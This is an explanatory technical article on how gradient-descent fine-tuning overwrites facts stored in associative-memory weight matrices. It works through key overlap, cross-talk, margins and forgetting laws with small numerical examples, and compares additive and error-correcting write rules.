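# How learning new facts by gradient descent overwrites facts already stored

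## What does it mean for a weight matrix to store a fact?

Catastrophic interference, also called catastrophic forgetting, is the tendency of an artificial neural network to lose what it has learned when it trains on something new. A neural network turns inputs into outputs using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. It learns by gradient descent, in which a training program measures the error in the output and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces that error. Gradient descent does not reserve separate weights for each fact. The same weights serve many facts at once, so a change that stores one fact can alter the answers to questions about others.

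This matters in practice for large language models, the networks behind chatbots. They predict text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and they learn many facts from the text on which developers first train them. Developers then usually fine-tune the model by running more gradient descent on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions with their answers. When those examples contain facts the model did not know, fine-tuning has to store them in weights that already hold the old ones.

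Researchers first saw the problem in much smaller networks. In 1989 the psychologists McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on 17 addition sums involving the number 1 until it answered all of them correctly, and then trained it on 17 sums involving the number 2. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) recounts that within one to five trials on the twos, accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 20%. Five trials later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth trial the network answered none of the first list correctly, even though learning that 2 + 5 is 7 gives no reason to change the answer to 1 + 5. People who learn one list of word pairs and then another also forget some of the first list, but they forget it gradually, so the result was awkward for psychologists who used such networks as models of human memory. *Connectionist models of recognition memory* (Ratcliff, 1990)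 reported the same rapid loss of well-learned items in a series of related networks. French attributed most of the forgetting to overlap between the internal patterns that represent different items, an idea that can be stated exactly for a single matrix.

### Keys, values and outer products

We can treat a fact as a question paired with an answer. The *key* is the vector (a list of d numbers) that represents what the question is about, such as the subject France and the attribute "capital". The *value* is the vector that represents the answer, Paris. An *associative memory* is a weight matrix W that produces the value when multiplied by the key.

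The classical recipe for such a matrix, which Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, trace to work by Kohonen in 1972, uses outer products. The outer product of a value v and a key k, written $v k^\top$, is the matrix whose entry in row a and column b is $v_a k_b$. Multiplying it by any vector x gives

$$(v k^\top)\,x = v\,(k^\top x),$$

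which is the value v scaled by the inner product of k and x. To get an inner product, one multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. For vectors of length one it equals the cosine of the angle between them: 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are perpendicular. To store n facts, add up their outer products:

$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i k_i^\top .$$

Presenting the key of fact i then gives

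$$W k_i = v_i\,\|k_i\|^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} v_j\,(k_j^\top k_i).$$

The first term is the desired answer. The sum after it is *cross-talk*, which mixes in every other value in proportion to the *key overlap*, the inner product of that value's key with the key presented. If the keys are orthonormal (each has length one and all are perpendicular to one another), the cross-talk is zero and W returns $v_i$ exactly. If the keys overlap, the output differs from $v_i$ unless the errors happen to cancel.

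Two facts in two dimensions show the effect. Let the value for Paris be (1, 0) and the value for Rome (0, 1). Give the French question the key (1, 0) and the Italian question the key (0.6, 0.8), so that both keys have length one and their overlap is 0.6. The two outer products add up to

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the French key returns (1, 0.6), which is Paris plus six tenths of Rome. Before the Italian fact went in, the same key returned (1, 0). Had the Italian key been (0, 1), the French answer would have stayed clean.

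### From a vector to an answer

A language model has to end with a token. It holds a vector $u_y$ for each candidate answer y and gives that candidate a score, the inner product of $u_y$ with the memory's output: $s_y = u_y^\top W k$. The candidate with the highest score wins. During training, the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities,

$$p_y = \frac{e^{s_y}}{\sum_z e^{s_z}},$$

and the usual measure of error is the cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$ for the correct answer y. It is zero when the model gives the correct answer a probability of one, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero.

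In the example, if the candidate vectors are the values themselves, the French question gives Paris a score of 1 and Rome a score of 0.6. Without the Italian fact, Rome would have scored 0. Adding that fact lowers the probability of Paris from 0.73 to 0.60 and raises the cross-entropy from 0.31 to 0.51, but the model still answers Paris.

An answer is correct as long as its *margin*, the score of the correct answer minus the score of its strongest competitor, is above zero. Here the margin shrank from 1 to 0.4, so the answer is still right. A memory can therefore contain a good deal of cross-talk without making a mistake. *MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as storing a set of facts if every margin is positive. The paper splits each margin into a signal, which comes from the fact's own outer product, and cross-talk, which comes from all the others. A model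 forgets a fact, in the sense of wrongly answering a question it used to get right, when the sum of signal and cross-talk becomes negative, though the fact's outer product may still be in the weight matrix.

### Three events that go by the name of overwriting

Sometimes the goal is to overwrite a fact. If Italy moved its capital to Milan, the key $k$ for Italy should return $v_{\text{Milan}}$ instead of $v_{\text{Rome}}$. When $k$ has length one, adding $(v_{\text{Milan}} - v_{\text{Rome}})\,k^\top$ to $W$ makes that change.

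The same addition also changes the output for any other key $k'$, by $(v_{\text{Milan}} - v_{\text{Rome}})$ times the overlap $k^\top k'$. A *write* is the change to the weights that stores one new fact, and *interference* is the change that a write to one key causes in the output for another. McCloskey and Cohen saw this unintended damage in their experiments with sums, and the term "catastrophic interference" refers to it.

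A memory can also run out of capacity, when it has to store so many facts that no setting of its weights gets them all right. Interference can happen well before that. The two-by-two matrix above had the capacity to store both facts, and the French margin still fell by more than half. When a language model forgets during fine-tuning, we need experiments to tell whether the cause is interference or a lack of capacity.

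### Why keys overlap

Keeping all keys perpendicular would prevent interference, but d dimensions have room for only d mutually perpendicular vectors, so a matrix with d² weights would hold only d facts. With random keys, it can hold far more. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) points out that random keys are nearly orthonormal in high dimensions, with lengths close to one and overlaps of around $1/\sqrt{d}$. Each overlap therefore adds little interference, and positive and negative contributions partly cancel.

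Barnfield and colleagues estimate the remaining cross-talk between facts. With n random facts in the matrix, the correct answer scores about 1. Wrong answers scatter around zero with a typical size of $\sqrt{n}/d$, and the highest of them reaches about $\sqrt{2n \log n}/d$. For 10,000 facts and d = 1,000, the typical wrong score is 0.1 and the highest is roughly 0.43. The correct answer therefore still scores highest, even though the matrix holds ten times as many facts as it has dimensions and every output contains cross-talk.

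Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) proved in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* how many facts such a matrix can store. For random keys and values, with a different answer to each question, the plain sum of outer products recalls all N facts once the number of weights, d², exceeds N by a factor that grows only as a power of log N. Capacity is therefore proportional to the number of weights, up to that logarithmic factor. They proved a similar result for a two-layer network, and for a one-layer transformer that must find a subject and a relation among irrelevant tokens and produce the matching answer. When they trained such transformers of various shapes, the largest set of facts a model could learn to 99% accuracy grew linearly with its parameter count. No method can do much better, because N facts, each with M equally likely answers, take N log M bits to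 store.

Barnfield and colleagues proved that, with random Gaussian vectors and a large enough memory, a single matrix with d² weights can recall all n facts if d² is above 2n log n, but not if it is below. The plain sum of outer products needs d² above 8n log n, which is four times as many weights.

A memory that stores many facts for its number of weights therefore has overlapping keys, meaning keys that are not perpendicular. Changing the value stored under one key also changes what the memory returns for the others.

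### Why the picture applies to transformers

Most large language models are transformers, whose layers alternate between two kinds of block. Attention blocks move information between positions in the text, and feed-forward blocks, also called MLPs, process each position separately. A feed-forward block multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function (such as ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero) and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

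*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) treats this block as a memory with thousands of slots. Each row of the first matrix responds to some pattern in the input, and the strength of the response determines how much the matching row of the second matrix contributes to the output. The paper calls each row of the first matrix a key, but in the sense used above, the key for the second matrix is the whole list of responses.

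They tested this interpretation on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. For each of 160 randomly chosen slots, they collected the 25 text fragments that produced the strongest response, and graduate students in language processing looked for patterns in them. The students found at least one pattern for every slot. In the lower layers the pattern was often a shared last word, while in the upper layers it was more often a topic, such as television shows.

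The evidence on the output side is weaker. In the upper layers, the token that a slot promoted most matched the real next token of its top fragment in up to 3.5% of slots. That is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but most slots do not simply predict the next token. A typical input also activated hundreds of slots per layer, and in at least about 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual slot. Each fact therefore seems to be spread over many weights rather than stored in a slot of its own.

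Training by gradient descent also gives a reason to treat a weight matrix as a memory. Bietti and colleagues proved that, with fixed input and output vectors, gradient descent on the cross-entropy yields a rescaled copy of the starting matrix plus a weighted sum of outer products. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) had already shown more generally that any linear layer trained by gradient descent amounts to a key-value memory of its training examples. Garcia and colleagues show that a whole feed-forward block equals an outer-product memory if one takes its internal responses as the keys and rescales them to remove their correlations. These results are close to identities and hold whatever the layer has learned. They justify applying the mathematics of cross-talk to transformers, but they cannot show where a particular fact is stored.

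### What the picture leaves out

Researchers disagree about which parts of a large transformer hold facts. *The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory in language models, describes the feed-forward account, a rival account that gives attention the larger role, and work on "knowledge circuits" that run through both. The disagreement may matter less for interference than it seems to. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) explains forgetting with a one-matrix memory and also analyzes a version with several memories that read their keys at different layers. In that version, the bound on the disturbance to an old fact still rises with key overlap, summed over all the memories.

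Real keys overlap more than random ones. *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) describes transformer keys as dense and overlapping, so that recall mixes in values from other memories, although a more selective nonlinear function reduces the mixing. By contrast, keys with about seven non-zero entries out of 3,368 rarely overlap. In a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, Kaplan and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.45 between the internal vectors of real cities and those of meaningless identifiers, whereas the average for random vectors would be near zero. Capacity theorems that assume random keys therefore overestimate the capacity for real ones.

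Attention also complicates recall because it passes the feed-forward block a slightly noisy key. When Garcia and colleagues inserted a fact-storing block into a small transformer, recall lagged until the smallest margin was well above zero. So a transformer can fail to recall a fact with a small margin even when the block, tested alone, gets it right.

The largest simplification is that the keys are fixed. Nichani and colleagues fix the vectors for questions and answers in their capacity proofs, and Kaplan and colleagues fix the keys when they derive the effect of fine-tuning. In a real model, the key for France at a given layer is computed by all the layers below it, and fine-tuning normally changes those layers too. New training can therefore damage an old fact by changing either the matrix that receives the key or the key itself. With the keys fixed, only changes to the matrix can cause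 damage, and the damage from a single gradient step has an exact formula.

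## What does a gradient step on a new fact do to the facts already stored?

Suppose a memory $W$ outputs "Italy" for the Milan key, and training must now add the fact that Bergadena is in Greece. Bergadena is a fictional city whose name Kaplan and colleagues made from pieces of Bergamo and Pasadena, so that a language model would have no stored facts about it but would still process the name much like that of a real city.

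Write $k_j$ for the key of the new fact and $a_j$ for its answer. Gradient descent needs to know how the cross-entropy L changes with each weight, and the easiest route goes through the scores. When the score of answer y rises slightly, the cross-entropy changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_y} = p_y - \mathbf{1}[y = a_j],$$

where the last term is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for every other. Raising the correct answer's score therefore reduces the error, at a rate equal to the probability that the answer still lacks. Raising a wrong answer's score increases the error at a rate equal to that answer's probability. Since $s_y = u_y^\top W k_j$, the gradient of each score with respect to the matrix is the outer product $u_y k_j^\top$. Multiplying the two and adding over all answers gives the gradient of the cross-entropy, and a step of size η (the learning rate) in the opposite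 direction changes the matrix by

$$\Delta W_j = \eta\,(u_{a_j} - \bar u_j)\,k_j^\top, \qquad \bar u_j = \sum_y p_y u_y .$$

$\bar u_j$ is the average of all the answer vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives them. The update is an outer product, as in the classical recipe, but it writes only the difference between the right answer and what the model already predicts. If the model already gave Greece a probability of one, the difference would be zero and the matrix would not change.

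Now present the key $k_h$ of an old fact, such as Milan. The score of each answer y has changed by

$$u_y^\top \Delta W_j\, k_h = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_{a_j} - \bar u_j\rangle \;\times\; \rho_{jh}, \qquad \rho_{jh} = \langle k_j, k_h\rangle .$$

The change to an old fact is the product of an answer-side factor and the key overlap $\rho_{jh}$. The answer-side factor depends on the new fact and the candidate answer but is the same for every old fact, so only the overlap determines which old facts the step affects and how strongly.

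The push does not always do harm. If the new fact has the same answer as the old one and the keys overlap positively, the write raises the right score and widens the old fact's margin. When the answers differ and the answer vectors are orthonormal, the margin of the old answer over the new one falls by

$$\eta\,\rho_{jh}\,(1 - p_{\text{new}} + p_{\text{old}}),$$

where both probabilities are the ones the model gives in reply to the *new* question. The loss is largest, close to $2\eta\rho_{jh}$, when the model confidently answers the new question with the old fact's answer. That is a natural mistake for a model to make about an unfamiliar name that resembles a familiar one.

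### Milan and Bergadena in two dimensions

Let the vectors for Italy and Greece be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let these be the only two answers. The memory starts as

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

so Milan's key (1, 0) gives Italy a score of 2 and Greece a score of 0. Bergadena's key is (0.8, 0.6), which has length one and an overlap of 0.8 with Milan's. Before any training the new key gives Italy 1.6 and Greece 0, and the model places Bergadena in Italy with a probability of 0.83.

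With η = 1, the first gradient step adds 0.83 times the outer product of (−1, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). Milan's margin falls by 2 × 0.83 × 0.8 = 1.33, from 2 to 0.67. A second step lowers it to −0.11, so the memory now outputs Greece for Milan. The table shows the results for both facts, and for the same steps with a Bergadena key that overlaps Milan's by only 0.1.

| | Milan, overlap 0.8 | Bergadena, overlap 0.8 | Milan, overlap 0.1 | Bergadena, overlap 0.1 |
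|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin before training | 2.00 | −1.60 | 2.00 | −0.20 |
| After 1 step | 0.67 | 0.06 | 1.89 | 0.90 |
| After 2 steps | −0.11 | 1.03 | 1.83 | 1.48 |
| After 100 steps | about −3.5 | about 5.3 | about 1.45 | about 5.3 |

With the smaller overlap, Milan loses only 0.11 in the first step, a twelfth of what it lost before, although the overlap is an eighth of what it was. The rest of the difference comes from a smaller initial error. A key that barely overlaps Milan's retrieves little of Milan's answer, so the model's initial prediction for Bergadena barely favors any answer and needs less correction.

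After one step with the large overlap, both answers are right. Stopping there would have kept both facts, but the cross-entropy is still high because the model gives Greece a probability of only 0.52, so gradient descent keeps widening Bergadena's margin. In this example, Milan's margin falls by the overlap times the gain in Bergadena's margin, regardless of the learning rate or the number of steps. Milan's answer flips once Bergadena's margin has gained 2 / 0.8 = 2.5, when the model gives Greece a probability of about 0.71. With an overlap of 0.1, the gain would have to reach 20, and by then the probability of Greece would be almost 1.

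*Learning Associative Memories with Gradient Descent* (Cabannes, Şimşek and Bietti, 2024) shows that when a memory of this kind learns a single fact with two possible answers, the margin grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps. The margin therefore grows more and more slowly but never stops growing, and the same is true of the damage to an overlapping old fact that is absent from the training data.

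### The matrix had room for both

Nothing forced the memory to give up Milan. The matrix

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -2.67 \\ 0 & 3.33 \end{pmatrix}$$

returns (2, 0) for Milan's key and (0, 2) for Bergadena's, to within rounding, so both facts have a margin of 2. Two keys that point in different directions always allow this in two dimensions. More generally, a matrix can give every fact the answer one likes as long as the keys are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. The loss of Milan is interference in a memory with capacity to spare.

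Gradient descent finds such a matrix if it trains on both facts. With two facts of overlap α and training frequencies $p_1$ and $p_2$, Cabannes and colleagues give the change in the margin of fact 1 at each step as

$$\Delta m_1 = c\,\eta\left(\frac{p_1}{1+e^{m_1}} - \frac{\alpha\, p_2}{1+e^{m_2}}\right),$$

where c is the squared distance between the two answer vectors (2 in the example). The same formula with the labels exchanged gives the change for fact 2. Each fact pulls its own margin up and, if α is positive, drags the other's down. The pull strengthens as a fact's margin shrinks, because the fraction $1/(1+e^{m})$ is just the probability of the wrong answer. A fact in trouble therefore defends itself, provided that it is in the training data. Fine-tuning on Bergadena alone sets Milan's frequency to zero. Its pull disappears from the formula and only the drag remains.

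If training restarts from the same memory but gives the two facts equal weight, Milan's margin falls to 0.76 by the fifth step and then begins to rise. Bergadena's answer is right from the third step on. Cabannes and colleagues proved that, when training starts from an empty memory, both margins end up positive for any learning rate. But if one fact is much more frequent and the overlap is large, a big first step can make the model confidently wrong about the rare fact, and the error on it can spike arbitrarily high before further training corrects it.

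Lack of capacity causes a different kind of error in the same model. With three facts in two dimensions, Cabannes and colleagues found cases where the matrix with the lowest possible cross-entropy gets the most frequent fact wrong. Further training on all three facts would not correct this error, because the loss is already at its minimum.

### The same push in a real network

The first-order argument survives, in a more general form, in a network with many matrices and moving keys. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, study how a training step on one example alters the model's predictions on another. As *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) restates their result for the first token of an answer, the log-probabilities at an old input x′ change after a step on a new pair (x, y) by

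$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x') = -\eta\, A(x')\, K(x', x)\, G(x, y) + \text{terms of order } \eta^2 .$$

Here G is the gradient of the error with respect to the scores, which equals the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer. K, the neural tangent kernel, contains the inner products between the gradients of the scores at the two inputs, taken with respect to all trainable weights. A converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities. For a single matrix with fixed keys, K is the key overlap times a table of inner products between answer vectors, and the formula reduces to the two factors above. In a deep network, the relevant overlap is a similarity between gradients, and every trained layer contributes to it. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this kind of influence may be why a fine-tuned model sometimes answers question A with facts from the answer to question B.

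*What Will My Model Forget?* (Jin and Ren, 2024) reports one such transfer in FLAN-T5, a language model already trained to follow instructions. Jin and Ren trained it to correct its answer to a multiple-choice question about research methods. Afterwards it gave the wrong answer to a question it had previously got right, which asked whether two sentences about losing weight were duplicates. The topics have nothing obvious in common. On the research question, the training lowered the scores of "duplicates" and "not" by 3.78 and 3.38, which didn't affect the answer because neither word was plausible there. About a tenth of these changes carried over to the old question, where "duplicates" lost 0.40 and "not" lost 0.26. "Duplicates" had led by only 0.07, so losing 0.14 more than "not" put it behind.

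The answer-side push also appears in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, by Sun, Aksitov and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025). They trained models on 1,320 short texts, one at a time, each built around one of twelve keywords. One text described vermilion as the colour of joy. After learning it, the model also gave vermilion as the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin. The keyword spread much less to prompts on other themes, such as countries or jobs, as we would expect if prompts on the same theme have more similar keys.

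Sun and colleagues could also predict the spread before training. Keywords spread when the model had given them a probability below about one in a thousand in their new context, and hardly at all above that. This threshold may come from the total increase in score that a keyword needs to become likely. A word that starts at one in 100,000 needs a larger increase than one that starts at one in a thousand, and the worked example suggests that old answers are weakened in proportion to that increase. The size of a single gradient step cannot explain the threshold, because the push towards a keyword is proportional to one minus its probability, which is already 0.999 at one in a thousand and barely rises for rarer words.

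Jin and Ren tested the fixed-key formula directly. For each correction, they used the overlap between the model's final-layer vectors to predict which old examples the model would forget. They scored the predictions by F1, a measure out of 100 that penalises both false alarms and misses. When training changed only the output layer, the keys entering that layer stayed fixed, and the formula scored between 59 and 70 across three models. It beat a simple rule that flags the examples that corrections most often damage on two of the three models.

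When training changed the whole network, or small low-rank additions to its matrices (a method called LoRA), the formula scored between 13 and 43, while the simple rule scored between 41 and 56. So final-layer overlap is a fair guide when the keys stay fixed, but a poor one in ordinary fine-tuning. The experiment does not show how much of the failure comes from changes in the keys and how much from overlaps at other layers, which the forecast ignored. Even with fixed keys, the forecasts were far from perfect, partly because the formula describes one small step and each correction took 100 steps.

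### Thousands of new facts at once

Fine-tuning usually writes many facts, and an old fact receives a push from each of them. Kaplan and colleagues add up the pushes from M new facts, computing every update from the weights as they were before training. The score of answer y for the old fact h then changes by

$$\delta_y(h) = \eta \sum_{j=1}^{M} \langle u_y,\; u_{a_j} - \bar u_j\rangle\, \rho_{jh}.$$

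To see how this sum grows, they treat the answer vectors as random unit vectors in d dimensions, which overlap slightly, as random keys do. The sum then splits into an average part and a random part.

The average part, or bias, is

$$\mu_y(h) = \eta \sum_{j=1}^{M} \bigl(\mathbf{1}[y = a_j] - p_y(x_j)\bigr)\,\rho_{jh},$$

where $p_y(x_j)$ is the probability that the model gives to answer y for new question j. Suppose that Bergadena is the only new fact whose answer is Greece. Greece's score for Milan then gets one upward push, of size $\eta(1-p)\rho$, and a series of small downward ones from all the new questions to which Greece is a wrong answer. Under the conditions discussed below, the total stays bounded however many facts join the training set. The upward push also fades as the model learns where Bergadena is.

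The random part comes from accidental resemblances between answer vectors. Teaching the model that some other invented town is in Peru shifts Greece's score slightly, because the vectors for Peru and Greece are not exactly perpendicular. Each such shift has a typical size of $\eta\rho_{jh}/\sqrt d$ and can go either way. Random shifts partly cancel, so their squares add up rather than their sizes, as in a random walk. Kaplan and colleagues prove that the variance of the total is at most

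$$\frac{C\,\eta^2}{d}\,S_h, \qquad S_h = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \rho_{jh}^2,$$

for some constant C. $S_h$, the sum of squared overlaps, equals the number of new facts times their mean squared overlap with the old one.

Suppose d = 1,000, η = 1 and there are 10,000 new facts, with C set to 1 for simplicity. If every new key overlaps Milan's by 0.1, $S_h$ is 100 and the typical disturbance is 0.32, far too small to overturn a margin of 2. If the overlaps are 0.7, $S_h$ is 4,900 and the typical disturbance is 2.2, which is larger than the margin.

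An old fact is lost when the disturbance in favour of some competitor exceeds its margin $m_h$. If the random part follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution, and the bias is small enough to ignore, this gives the forgetting law of Kaplan and colleagues:

$$\Pr[\text{forget } h] \approx g\!\left(\frac{m_h}{\eta\sqrt{S_h/d}}\right),$$

where g is a decreasing function. Forgetting should become more likely with a higher learning rate, more new facts or larger overlaps, and less likely with a wider margin or more dimensions. The number of new facts enters through its square root, so doubling every overlap does as much harm as quadrupling the number of facts. To get a feel for g, imagine a single competitor and a disturbance that follows the normal distribution exactly. A fact whose margin is twice the typical disturbance has a 2% chance of being lost. Once the disturbance has doubled, the chance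 is 16%.

One of their side results fits the role of the margin. In two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 11 to 12 percentage points on facts the models had recalled reliably, but by 18 to 19 points on facts they had recalled only under some phrasings of the prompt.

### Why the law gives rankings and not rates

The law contains several quantities that nobody has measured. The constant C is unknown, and the proof gives only an upper limit on the variance, which the law uses as if it were the actual size of the disturbance. The function g depends on the Gaussian approximation, which Kaplan and colleagues call a heuristic. The η in the formula applies to a single idealised matrix, so the learning rate of a 28-layer network cannot be substituted for it directly. These unknowns matter less when comparing runs that have the same model, the same old facts and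 the same number of new facts, and differ only in their keys. The run with larger overlaps should then forget more. Kaplan and colleagues therefore use the law to predict how runs rank in forgetting, not to estimate a forgetting rate or an exponent.

Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments also break some of the proof's conditions. The proof requires that every new fact has a different answer and that none of these is the answer to the old fact. In the experiments, up to a million invented places are assigned to real countries, so many new facts share an answer, and the old facts' answers come from the same list of countries. The overlap between old and new answers seems to matter little, since forgetting for name-like keys stayed between 38 and 41 points when they replaced the real countries in the new facts with invented names or random labels.

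Repetition among the new answers is a more serious problem, because a thousand new facts that all have the answer Greece push in the same direction instead of in random directions. Kaplan and colleagues reply that the constant C then grows with the number of repetitions, and that forgetting still rises with $S_h$ as long as that number is fixed. But with a fixed list of countries, the number of repetitions grows with the number of facts, so the square-root dependence on M is unproven in the setting of the experiments.

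Another condition has the same weakness. It limits the total probability that the model, before training, assigns to any one answer across all the new questions. Kaplan and colleagues consider this plausible because the model has not yet learned the new facts. But the probabilities for each question add up to one, so with M questions and N possible answers, at least one answer must have a total of M/N or more. With a million questions and about 200 countries as possible answers, that total is at least about 5,000, which makes the limit on the variance too loose to be useful.

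With raw cosines as its overlaps, the law gets the order of damage wrong when the number of new facts varies as well as the type of key. At the last layer, names like Bergadena had an average cosine of 0.71 with real cities, compared with 0.45 for random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Using these cosines, a million identifiers would give an $S_h$ of at least 200,000, while ten thousand name-like keys would give at most 10,000. The law therefore predicts more damage from the identifiers, but they did about 4 points of damage and the name-like keys about 10. This does not contradict the theorem, which sets only an upper limit on the effect.

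One likely reason is that the raw cosine counts a component that nearly all keys share. The push along this component is proportional to the sum of $u_{a_j} - \bar u_j$ over all the new facts. That sum becomes zero once the model's average prediction matches the average of the new answers, which can happen before the model learns any individual new fact. Until then, the push affects all old facts together. Afterwards, interference comes mainly from the parts of the keys that differ between facts. If this explanation is right, the overlap in the law should exclude the shared component.

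The answer vectors are not random either, since training gives related words correlated vectors, as Cabannes and colleagues note. Their analysis omits this and other features of large models, including interactions between layers and optimizers that adapt the step size. Commonly used adaptive optimizers rescale the gradient separately for each weight, so the change to a matrix is no longer exactly an outer product.

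The keys also move during training. Kaplan and colleagues tracked the internal vectors of old entities at the network's middle layer while the model learned 10,000 name-like facts, and found that they drifted by about 11%, measured as one minus the cosine with the original vector. The law has no term for this movement. It also can't describe the recovery of an old fact, because $S_h$ can only grow as new facts are added. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) reports such a recovery in OLMo 2 1B, a small language model. Recall of old facts collapsed while the model could still recall almost none of the new ones, then recovered if the new facts were about invented people.

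Finally, the sum over new facts treats them as if training wrote them all at once. In the Italy–Greece example, the first step corrects part of the error that drives the second, so Milan's margin ends at −0.11. Computing both steps from the starting weights would put it at −0.66. The sum also ignores order, so in the law the first of 10,000 new facts does as much damage to Milan as an equally overlapping one at the end, and no new fact disturbs another.

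## How quickly do old facts fade when facts are written one after another?

When facts are written one at a time, each write starts from the weights left by the previous one and can damage any fact stored earlier. How quickly a fact fades depends on the rule for writing. The two classical rules for a linear memory fail in different ways.

### Two rules for writing a fact

The *additive rule*, also called Hebbian after the psychologist Donald Hebb, is the classical outer-product recipe applied one fact at a time:

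$$W \leftarrow W + v k^\top .$$

*Formal models of memory based on temporally-varying representations* (Howard, 2022) uses this rule to model how people learn word pairs such as "pupil" and "river". The rule's update doesn't depend on what the memory already returns, so writing the same pair twice makes the memory return 2v instead of v, as *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) points out.

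The *error-correcting rule*, or delta rule, writes only the difference between the value and the current output:

$$W \leftarrow W + (v - Wk)\,k^\top .$$

If the key has length one, the new output is Wk + (v − Wk) = v. The same idea appears in psychology in the Rescorla–Wagner model of conditioning (1972), where an association changes according to how well the learner already predicts the outcome.

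Gradient descent on one fact makes the same write if the loss is half the squared distance between Wk and v. Each step of size η adds η(v − Wk)kᵀ to W, which multiplies the difference v − Wk by 1 − η. By convergence, these steps sum to (v − Wk)kᵀ, where W is the matrix before training.

This is also the smallest change to the weights that stores the fact. Any change Δ that does so must satisfy Δk = v − Wk. It must therefore equal (v − Wk)kᵀ plus some matrix Z that returns zero for the key k. The two parts are perpendicular, so the sum of the squared entries of Δ is

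$$\|\Delta\|^2 = \|v - Wk\|^2 + \|Z\|^2,$$

which is smallest when Z is zero. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, use the general version: gradient descent on squared error, run to convergence on any batch that a linear model can fit, ends at the nearest weights that fit it.

The smallest change to the weights may not be the one that damages old facts least, so some closed-form edits instead measure a change by its effect on typical old keys. In the Paris and Rome example, where the two keys overlap by 0.6, the additive rule left Paris with a margin of 0.4. The error-correcting rule stores Rome perfectly, but the French key now returns (0.64, 0.6), which reduces the margin to 0.04. To store Rome perfectly, the rule had to remove Paris from the Italian key's output, and because the keys overlap, this also weakened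 Paris in the French key's output.

The additive rule cannot replace an outdated fact. *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers* (2026) tests this in a 128-dimensional memory by writing an old value and then a new one under the same key. The score is the output's cosine similarity to the new value minus its cosine similarity to the old one. The error-correcting rule scores 0.999, while the additive rule scores about zero because it returns both values equally. The error-correcting rule loses most of its advantage if the key varies from one write to the next, scoring 0.384 at a noise level of 0.10 and 0.128 at 0.20.

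### The fate of one old fact

The calculation below, which is original and not a published result, shows how much of an old fact is left after M further writes. Suppose all keys are independent random unit vectors in d dimensions, the values are unit vectors perpendicular to one another, and the memory was empty before the old fact was written. The output for the old key then consists of a *signal*, the amount of the old value it still contains, and noise from the values of later facts.

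Under the additive rule, the signal stays at 1 because nothing removes the old value. The square of a random overlap averages 1/d, so the cross-talk from M later facts has a noise energy (expected squared length) of M/d.

Under the error-correcting rule, each write first multiplies the memory by $I - k k^\top$, where I is the identity matrix, and then adds $v k^\top$. The multiplication deletes whatever the memory held along the new key. If the old key is $k_0$ and the later ones are $k_1$ to $k_M$, the remaining signal is

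$$k_0^\top (I - k_1 k_1^\top)\cdots(I - k_M k_M^\top)\,k_0 .$$

The average of $k k^\top$ over random unit vectors is I/d, so each factor multiplies the expected signal by 1 − 1/d:

$$\text{expected signal} = \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{d}\right)^{M}.$$

The noise follows from the same averages. The latest fact contributes an energy of 1/d, the one before it (1/d)(1 − 1/d), and so on back to the first, because later writes erase part of each contribution. The sum is

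$$\text{noise energy} = 1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{d}\right)^{M}.$$

For d = 1,000 and M = 1,000, the additive memory has a signal of 1 and a noise energy of 1, while the error-correcting memory has a signal of 0.37 and a noise energy of 0.63. Up to d random keys are linearly independent, so the matrix could have stored nearly all of these facts, and the fading comes from interference rather than a lack of room.

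To see when the answer becomes wrong, suppose there are 1,000 possible answers in these 1,000 dimensions. A wrong answer then has a typical score of $\sqrt{\text{noise energy}/1000}$. The highest wrong score is at most about $\sqrt{2\ln 1000} \approx 3.7$ times that, as in the estimate of Barnfield and colleagues.

| Writes since the old fact | Additive: correct answer | Additive: best wrong answer | Error-correcting: correct answer | Error-correcting: best wrong answer |
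|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| 2,200 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| 72,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |

The old fact survives about 2,200 error-correcting writes and about 72,000 additive ones, but only the error-correcting memory returns the newest value exactly. In the additive memory, every fact has the same signal and noise regardless of age, so all the facts become unreliable at the same time.

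In *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2025) derive the same ratio of noise to signal for the additive rule and conclude that a memory needs about as many dimensions as facts. That is right if the whole value must be recovered with little noise, but choosing the best of 1,000 answers tolerates far more noise.

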